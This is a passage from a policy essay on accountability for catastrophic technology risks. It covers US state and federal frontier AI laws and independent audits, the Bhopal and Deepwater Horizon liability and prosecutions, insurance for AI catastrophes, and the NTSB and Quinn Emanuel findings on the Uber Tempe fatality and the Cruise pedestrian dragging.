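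California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that hid a test result, as Boeing did, could therefore face a penalty if someone discovered it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

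New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

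The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would extend this idea to the whole country.

| | Who writes the framework? | Who must check the developer's work? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer | No outside auditor |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The developer | No outside auditor |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 |
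| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, to federal minimum requirements | An independent auditor, yearly; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier |

So California and New York rely on the developer's own assessment, apart from whatever the state or a whistleblower can uncover. Illinois and the federal bill also leave the first assessment to the developer, but they require someone else to check it.

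The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of examination. One is a yearly audit that checks whether a developer complied with its own framework. It covers developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million in the past three years. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the result. This audit would catch a company that violated its framework, but a company could comply fully with a weak framework, just as Boeing could build a compliant plane that was unsafe.

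The second examination deals with that problem. Developers that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not ask for a softer version first. It would cover models used internally as well as those on sale.

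The bill's definition of "adequate" is weaker than ALARP, the British standard for oil platforms. The bill requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and $20 billion in expected harm, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve the harm. The model would pass without the safeguard. Under ALARP, the developer would have to add it, because it costs far less than the $10 billion of expected harm it prevents.

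Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical incident, or 24 if it put lives in imminent danger, and penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, the commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order would cost up to $10 million a day. The secretary could use this power to stop a model in an emergency, whereas the FAA can refuse to let a plane enter service.

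The bill would also override the three state laws' rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

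### How much can an audit establish?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. Under the plan, auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Four AI Assurance Levels grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

Level 1 is the best that auditors currently do. They rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2 they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the organisation. Level 3 is more demanding, and at level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced, but consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible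 for now.

An auditor who relied on Boeing's description of MCAS would have made the same mistake as the FAA, but one with access to internal test records might have found the 10-second reaction time if they had known to look for it.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Under that rule, the expansion of MCAS in 2016 would have cancelled any approval that depended on the earlier design. The rule would matter even more for AI, since developers change their models and the software around them far more often than Boeing changes a plane.

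The most familiar objection is that auditors go easy on clients who pay them. O'Connor's complaint about Boeing's consultant applies here, because under the FRONTIER Act a developer would choose its own auditor and could hire a different one later. Even if payment by results is banned, the auditor will still want to keep the client. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

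There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Rechecking would be harder for AI, because the risk from a model is much more difficult to measure than smoke from a chimney. But a government could copy the random assignment and the common fund at little cost.

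Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, relies on competition between verifiers and the government's power to revoke their licences. Under the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved to have inadequate safeguards. This would be a strong incentive if such failures often came to light, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its licence and attract more clients for years.

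Expertise outside the companies is also scarce, which was the original argument for delegation. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors form consortia and accrediting new auditors. Several co-authors work for organisations that do this kind of testing, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from the demand. To allow for the shortage, the bill gives the largest developers a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first verifier with spare capacity gets its licence.

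Businesses worry about the burden of audits. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's other lead sponsor, one supporter praises its spending threshold for sparing smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape". The objection is much weaker for the largest developers, and OpenAI has endorsed the plan (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). A company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an auditor, and may prefer one federal law to a different law in every state. Delaying a release would cost it more than the auditor's fees, but the bill lets a developer release a model without waiting for its verifier. The public could therefore be using a model for months before the verifier reports that its safeguards are inadequate.

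## Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon: who pays and who is punished

A gas leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and cost the factory's American parent company $470 million. An explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people in 2010 and cost BP about $65 billion. Most of BP's money covered pollution and lost business, so the two sums can't be used to compare the value placed on victims' lives. The gap also reflects where the victims could sue, what they had to prove, and how much each company could pay.

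### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a plant in Bhopal and set off a reaction. About 41 tonnes escaped and drifted over the city, exposing more than 500,000 people. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* notes that large German and Japanese companies would not store the chemical in big tanks. The plant was losing money, and its managers had cut staff, training and the tank's refrigeration.

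Nobody knows how many people died at Bhopal. The official toll is above 5,000, according to DW's *India*. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* gives estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* puts the total at up to 30,000. The range is wide partly because nobody set up a systematic long-term study of the survivors, many of whom had fled.

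The factory belonged to Union Carbide India Limited. Its American parent, Union Carbide, owned 50.9% of the shares, and Indian investors, including state-controlled banks, owned the rest. An American lawyer filed the first suit in the United States within days of the disaster. In March 1985 India made its government the victims' only legal representative, and the government sued in New York. It argued that Indian courts could not handle such a case, while Union Carbide, which could expect to pay less in India, argued that they could. In 1986 the American judge sent the case to India.

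The two sides settled in February 1989 for $470 million. The figure rested partly on a disputed estimate of 3,000 deaths, according to a 2005 review, *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, and Union Carbide's shares rose on news of the settlement. If India had divided the money equally among the 558,000 people it later counted as injured, each would have received about $840.

India's Supreme Court upheld the settlement in 1991 and ruled that the Indian state must cover any shortfall (Supreme Court Observer's *Additional Compensation for Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims*). This shifted the risk that the harm would prove worse than expected from the company to Indian taxpayers. In 2010 the government asked the court to make Union Carbide pay roughly $1 billion more. The court refused in *Union of India v Union Carbide Corporation* (2023), noting that the government had opposed earlier attempts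 by private parties to reopen the settlement.

The criminal cases went even more slowly. Police arrested Union Carbide's chief executive, Warren Anderson, when he visited Bhopal days after the leak, but he was released on bail, left India and never stood trial. In 1996 the Supreme Court reduced the charge against the Indian managers from culpable homicide to causing death by negligence, which carried at most two years in prison. A Bhopal court convicted seven of them in June 2010, more than 25 years after the leak, sentenced each to two years and granted them bail. The Supreme Court later rejected a petition to reopen the case and seek harsher sentences (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India*).

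### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas surged up a well that BP was about to seal and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig above. BP's supervisors and the rig's crew had misread a pressure test that showed the well was leaking. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The government estimated the total at 4.9 million barrels, and BP argued for much less. A court found that 3.19 million barrels had spilled into the sea, excluding the oil BP had collected.

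BP agreed in November 2012 to pay $4 billion and plead guilty to pollution offences, obstructing Congress and 11 counts of manslaughter. In 2014 a federal judge found it grossly negligent, which raised the maximum pollution penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel, or from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion in total. BP then settled with the federal government and five states for $20.8 billion, including a $5.5 billion pollution penalty.

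American law required an offshore operator to pay the full cost of the clean-up but capped its liability for damages at $75 million. The cap did not protect grossly negligent companies, and BP waived it early on. BP could afford the bill, but a small company that had drilled the same well would have gone bankrupt and left most of the losses with fishermen, hotels and taxpayers.

Prosecutors had much less success against individuals. They charged the two senior BP supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, under an old law on deaths at sea that requires only ordinary negligence. The courts held that the law covered only people who run a ship, so it did not apply to the two men, who supervised the well. In 2015 prosecutors dropped the remaining manslaughter charges, which required proof of gross negligence. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and received probation,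 a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence, and nobody went to prison over the accident.

| | Bhopal | *Deepwater Horizon* |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 5,000 officially; estimates up to 30,000 | 11 |
| Main company's cost | $470 million settlement | About $65 billion |
| Parent company convicted? | No, it never appeared for trial | A BP subsidiary pleaded guilty to manslaughter |
| Individuals convicted over the deaths | Seven Indian managers, in 2010 | None |

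### What the law has to decide

A negligence rule requires victims to prove that the company took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm caused by its unusually dangerous activities, however careful it was. This gives companies a reason to consider avoiding those activities altogether, and courts don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care with an unfamiliar technology.

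Strict liability in the English tradition has exceptions, including harm caused by a stranger's deliberate act. Union Carbide blamed the Bhopal leak on sabotage, but according to the 2005 review, numerous independent sources disputed this. In December 1986, in a case about a gas leak in Delhi, India's Supreme Court ruled that hazardous industries could no longer rely on these exceptions. It called the new rule absolute liability, and added that larger companies should pay more so that damages would deter them. Sabotage would not have been a defence under this rule, but Union Carbide settled, so no court ever made it pay under the rule.

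No final judgment settled whether the parent company, Union Carbide, was responsible. The law normally treats a subsidiary as a separate company, so its owners can lose only what they invested. Union Carbide maintained that its Indian subsidiary had built and run the plant. Dow Chemical, which bought Union Carbide in 2001, argues in *Government of India Curative Petition* that Indian courts lack jurisdiction over it because it does no business there directly. English law has since become somewhat more favourable to victims. In a 2019 case about pollution from a Zambian copper mine, the UK Supreme Court held that a parent company can owe a duty to its subsidiary's neighbours if it is involved enough in managing the subsidiary's operations. Without a rule like this, an AI developer could limit its liability by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

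Criminal law differs between countries too. American courts can convict a company for what its employees do at work. In its plea, BP admitted that its two supervisors' negligence had caused the deaths, though no court convicted either man of causing them. Boeing similarly admitted to fraud, but no employee was convicted of it. After the prosecution over the *Herald of Free Enterprise* failed, Britain passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Prosecutors no longer need to find one guilty senior person. They can instead show that the way senior managers organised the work was a substantial part of a gross failure of care. The first company convicted, in 2011, had eight employees, and most of those convicted since have also been small. It remains difficult to connect a death to senior management in a large company.

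### When a company cannot pay

Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion in assets and runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company cannot lose more than its $10 billion, so its expected liability is $100 million. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

Now suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and would halve the risk. Society should want it because it would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but it would save the company only $50 million, so a company that cared only about money would not pay for it. The company would also have no financial reason to make the accident less severe unless it could bring the damage below $10 billion.

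In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) applied this reasoning to AI companies and found that many startups could not survive a $20 billion judgment, though Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand by October 2026, enough to pay such a judgment, although it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Inability to pay remains a problem for smaller developers and for the largest accidents.

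Trout had expected insolvency to be the main distortion in the industry but concluded that it was not. Trout thinks the heads of OpenAI or xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they believe they are in a race for an enormous prize. That is a fair criticism of the calculation, which assumes a company weighs expected costs calmly. It also means that making AI companies able to pay would do more for victims than for prevention.

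### Insurance and the nuclear pool

If the law requires a company to carry insurance, victims can collect more than the company owns, and the company pays for some of the risk in advance through its premiums. The requirement improves safety only if the insurer charges careful companies less or refuses to cover careless ones. If every company pays the same, insurance makes carelessness cheaper, a problem known as moral hazard.

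The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the best-known attempt to insure against a catastrophe. The owner of each American nuclear plant buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that, the companies owe nothing and Congress decides what to do. The table shows how pools of different sizes would apply to the imaginary AI developer.

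| Money available | Total | Expected payout | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's assets | $10 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| Plus $2 billion of insurance | $12 billion | $120 million | 12% |
| Plus a pool like the nuclear one | $26 billion | $260 million | 26% |
| Plus $20 billion of insurance | $30 billion | $300 million | 30% |

Trout estimates that the most insurance any company can buy is about $20 billion, so ordinary insurance could not fully cover a $100 billion accident. A pool would also be harder to build for AI than for the nuclear industry, which spreads the cost over more than 90 reactors. If five AI developers had to cover $100 billion between them, each would owe $20 billion.

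Supporters of the cap on nuclear liability say it makes compensation quick and gave companies the confidence to build. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, see the cap's predictability as a model for AI, but acknowledge that capping liability does not limit the harm. Someone still has to bear the losses above the cap. Japan had no cap and made nuclear operators liable regardless of fault, but TEPCO could not pay for Fukushima, and the state had to keep it solvent so that it could compensate victims.

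### Proposals for AI

Kierans and colleagues argue that AI developers already face more liability than they may realise. American courts ask what a reasonable company would have done, which can be more than its competitors do. In 1932 a court found a tugboat company negligent for not carrying working radios, which would have warned of a storm, even though most tugs had none. Kierans and colleagues think courts could similarly find a developer negligent for not following voluntary standards. NIST, the American standards agency, suggests in its risk framework that developers plan how to halt development if a system poses an unacceptable risk, so a developer without such a plan may be breaching its duty of care.

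They go too far in suggesting that such a company would be liable for any damage that followed, because a victim would also have to show that a plan would have prevented the harm. They also propose, more practically, that developers document their tests and safety decisions, starting before training. They expect these records to protect careful companies in court, as such records have in aviation.

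In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil went further, proposing strict liability for dangerous AI development, plus punitive damages in smaller cases to account for catastrophes that no company could pay for. Suppose a type of failure causes one $1 trillion catastrophe for every 100 accidents that do $50 million of damage each. Courts could add $10 billion to the award in each smaller case, so that developers would pay for the catastrophe in instalments before it happened.

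This proposal directly addresses the insolvency problem, and it would make companies take near misses seriously. But the size of the extra award depends almost entirely on the ratio of small accidents to catastrophes, which nobody knows. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, which would limit the extra award here to about $450 million.

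Trout prefers requiring a few leading developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of insurance that covers only catastrophes. They would not be allowed to insure themselves through subsidiaries. Trout hopes they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would employ specialists to study the risk and could borrow engineers from the developers. If they refused, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in a larger market. Still, the proposal would improve on a general requirement to carry a small policy, which would mostly cover chatbots' everyday mistakes.

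### What insurers will cover now

Insurers, by contrast, are reportedly preparing to exclude AI risks (Jergler, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Most existing policies do not mention AI, which leaves customers unsure whether they are covered (Rosanes, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, 2026). Trout expects ordinary policies to pay for many small AI mishaps, but almost certainly not for a war-like attack, a radiological accident or the failure of critical infrastructure.

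The leading developers have little insurance for their size. Semafor reported that OpenAI had secured perhaps $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though the figure was disputed. That is 0.3% of the cost of a $100 billion accident. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company warned investors that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

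EconoFact explains that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents to predict losses. A single flaw in a popular model could also lead thousands of customers to claim at once. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. Cover of $300 million would then cost $18–30 million a year, while the expected payout at a 1% risk would be $3 million. Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover more than about $500 million.

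Cyber insurance gives some reason to think insurers could learn. American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which caused about $3 billion in insured losses worldwide. But as Trout points out, their policies excluded or limited many catastrophic losses, and the insurers have been better at pricing the market as a whole than at distinguishing careful customers from careless ones, which prevention requires.

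### Three objections to suing developers

Causation was fairly easy to prove after *Deepwater Horizon*, because the oil came from one well. Someone harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack might have to show which model the attacker used and that the attack would have failed without it. Kierans and colleagues note that even in hospital cases, courts cannot always tell a doctor's error from a software fault. A proposed EU directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and let them presume fault if a company refused, but the EU dropped it in 2025. A similar rule for frontier models, with a duty to keep records of what the models did, would help victims more than a new definition of negligence.

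Developers of open-weight models are even harder to hold liable. They publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, so they have no record of how people use the model, can't recall it, and can't stop anyone from removing its safeguards. Nuclear operators who fail to provide adequate security remain liable for what intruders do, and Kierans and colleagues would apply that principle to AI. But this only works if the court can reach the defendant, and many of the best open-weight models come from China. India spent decades pursuing Union Carbide, an American company, even though the Indian government and the American courts were on reasonably good terms.

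Fear of lawsuits can also make people less candid. A developer that records its doubts about a model creates evidence for anyone who later sues. Kierans and colleagues understate this risk when they present documentation as an advantage for companies. In 2001 Denmark protected pilots and air traffic controllers from punishment for most mistakes they reported promptly. Controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Investigators could then learn from incidents they would otherwise have missed, though the increase does not prove that flying became safer.

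Denmark did not protect gross negligence. AI law could make the same distinction by shielding honest incident reports from use in court while leaving developers liable for the harm itself. Under strict liability, this would do little to weaken victims' claims, because they would not have to prove carelessness.

### Does punishment improve safety?

Large penalties for disasters have a poor record of preventing later ones. One of BP's subsidiaries was still on probation for the Texas City explosion when *Deepwater Horizon* blew up in 2010. The rig's owner, Transocean, awarded its executives bonuses for that year, calling it the company's best for safety. TEPCO faced unlimited liability and still left its Fukushima plant exposed to a tsunami. These cases do not show how many accidents the threat of financial ruin prevented, but they are evidence against relying on it.

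The evidence for smaller and more frequent sanctions is better. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution at American paper mills reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, including at mills that had not been fined. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson found that when OSHA issued a press release about a large safety penalty, nearby workplaces in the same industry improved as much as they would have after 210 inspections. In both studies, managers saw that the regulator was active and had reason to think they might be penalized next.

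Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studies the insolvency problem among Texas oil and gas producers. The state began requiring them to post a bond or similar guarantee against environmental damage, phasing in the rule at different times for different firms. About 5% of producers, mostly small ones with worse environmental records than the rest, left the market immediately. Pollution then fell sharply. This is the best evidence that making companies able to pay for harm can prevent it, although leaking wells are far more common and easier to price than AI catastrophes.

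Bhopal led to reforms, but the settlement probably had little to do with them. India passed a general environmental law in 1986 and strengthened its factory law the next year, according to *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India*. The United States made companies tell the public which chemicals they used. Large chemical companies promised to apply the same standards everywhere. These changes all followed public outrage, and most came before Union Carbide had paid. The factory site is still contaminated, according to *Learning from the past to plan for the future*.

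There is much less evidence about punishing individuals, because governments rarely manage it. The prosecutions after Bhopal and *Deepwater Horizon* mostly reached people close to the plant or the well, who had not set the budgets. An executive who expects a subordinate to take the blame has little reason to change. The threat of prison is easier to justify for hiding a test result or falsifying a report than for misjudging a risk. Deception is easier to prove, and punishing it does not discourage honest people from reporting their errors.

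This favours fining AI companies modestly but often for breaches that regulators can check, such as late incident reports or missing access controls. The maximum penalties in the new state laws matter less than whether anyone enforces them. Compensation needs separate rules, because a fine large enough to deter a company may leave it with less money for its victims.

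## Uber and Cruise: the first accident inquiries into AI developers

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to take over if the software made a mistake. Five years later in San Francisco, a car with nobody at the wheel dragged an injured woman along the street. Cruise, the General Motors (GM) subsidiary that operated the car, did not properly tell regulators what had happened. Both companies were running unfinished machine-learning software among people who had not agreed to take part.

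### Six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's records. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

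| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
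| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Yet the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, held off braking for one second. Uber had added the delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but the car gave no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Vasquez grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before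 the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A rough calculation shows how much these rules mattered. When the delay began, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) and was about 22.3 metres from Herzberg. If it had braked at once at the hardest rate Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared, its speed at impact would have been:

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph

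But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more even without the delay.

The car, a Volvo XC90, came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got similar results with a real car and a dummy. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority. By December 2018 the two systems were running together.

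### The person in the driver's seat

Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Her personal phone was streaming a television talent show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been looking at the car's tablet, but its log showed no activity at the time. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her personal one, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

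People tend to monitor a machine less closely the more reliable it is, which researchers call automation complacency. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) describes a 2013 Google trial in which employees supervised self-driving cars during their commutes. Some typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes or fell asleep, and Google ended the trial within weeks.

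Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record problems on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet to make recording easier. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more cars. Some employees heard that the aim was to save on labour, which Uber denies. Its leaders were urging operators to "crush miles", and by the end of 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week. Mileage, a measure of how much Uber was testing, had become a target, much like the injury rate at Texas City.

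Uber filmed its operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, fired nine and retrained the rest. Vasquez's supervisor never reviewed any video of her. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives that some operators seemed poorly trained and that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Miller asked them to put a second person back in each car and to shrink the fleet.

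### What the board blamed

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

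Visual Expert, a website on human perception, argues that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's analysis of how badly people monitor automation. This is a good objection, because if people are "very poor at this task", as the NTSB wrote, a company that makes an operator its last defence should expect the operator to fail. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but when Vasquez appeared in court, newspapers reported that it had ranked her first among the causes.

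The NTSB's diagnosis of poor safety culture at Uber is better supported than INSAG's was at Chernobyl, because the NTSB identified specific things that were missing. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in the field. The NTSB's criticism that Uber neglected its own drug-testing policy is weaker evidence, because the NTSB had ruled out impairment of the operator as a factor in the crash.

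Arizona had attracted Uber by requiring very little of the company. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, tweeted "California may not want you; but AZ does!", and the cars left for Arizona the next day. After the crash, Ducey banned Uber's tests there.

Uber made extensive changes before it resumed testing that December:

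- The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalkers, and braked hard even if it could only make a crash less severe.
- Each car carried two people again, and a camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.
- A new safety department, separate from the engineers, took over training and operational safety, and any employee could ask for a halt to testing.
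- Tests took place only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph instead of 45.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. The company had designed the changes with that crash in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other surprises. Uber also began introducing a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. It expected to finish by 2024 but sold the division to another developer, Aurora, in December 2020, so nobody can tell whether its safety culture would have lasted.

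### Who answered for the death

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days, for a sum in the low millions of dollars according to the daughter, and later with other relatives. The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county because of the conflict of interest. The prosecutor there found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a short letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). With Uber no longer a possible defendant, the conflict ended and Maricopa County took the case back. It charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

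A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2016), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that a human operator with limited control over a complex automated system can absorb the blame for its failures in the same way, which protects the technology at the operator's expense.

Vasquez had more control than that definition suggests. She could take over just by touching the wheel or brake, she knew that Uber banned phones, and the show began streaming around the time she entered the test route. Complacency may explain a supervisor's drifting attention, but it does not excuse putting on a television programme. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had fired for taking a photo while on duty, told Wired that Vasquez's conduct went far beyond a lapse like his.

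Elish's idea fits Uber's treatment much better. The company chose the braking rules, switched off Volvo's system, removed the second operator and left most of the recordings unwatched. Vasquez controlled none of these decisions, and no court examined whether they were criminally reckless. A programme manager at Uber had phoned the Tempe detective to warn that Vasquez might take too much of the blame. Vasquez deserved some of it, but the prosecutors' decision left her as the only person prosecuted over the death.

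AI companies now ask people to approve the actions of AI agents, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and almost every action is harmless. Approvers are likely to become complacent for the same reason that Vasquez's colleagues did. Kroll and colleagues warn that many approaches to AI safety end up shifting responsibility onto front-line developers and users. A company that relies on human approval should at least measure whether it works, for example by inserting harmful requests and counting how many the approvers catch. If the approvers miss many of these requests, the company should be the one held responsible for the next failure.

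### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. Cruise said the software had classified the collision as a side impact, when the car had hit her head-on. The car therefore tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet forward. She survived. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor bump, so this was another accident of the kind Leveson describes, in which software does what its designers intended but in the wrong situation.

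Cruise's employees knew about the dragging when they met regulators, but they relied on a video that did not play properly (CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision*). Cruise blamed its internet connection, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). Any of the employees could have told the regulators about the dragging. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and Cruise soon halted operations nationwide.

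GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and criticised an "us-versus-them mentality" towards officials (Rogerson, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, 2024). They concluded that nobody had intended to deceive regulators (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident*, 2024).

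In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had left out that its car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities commission $112,500.

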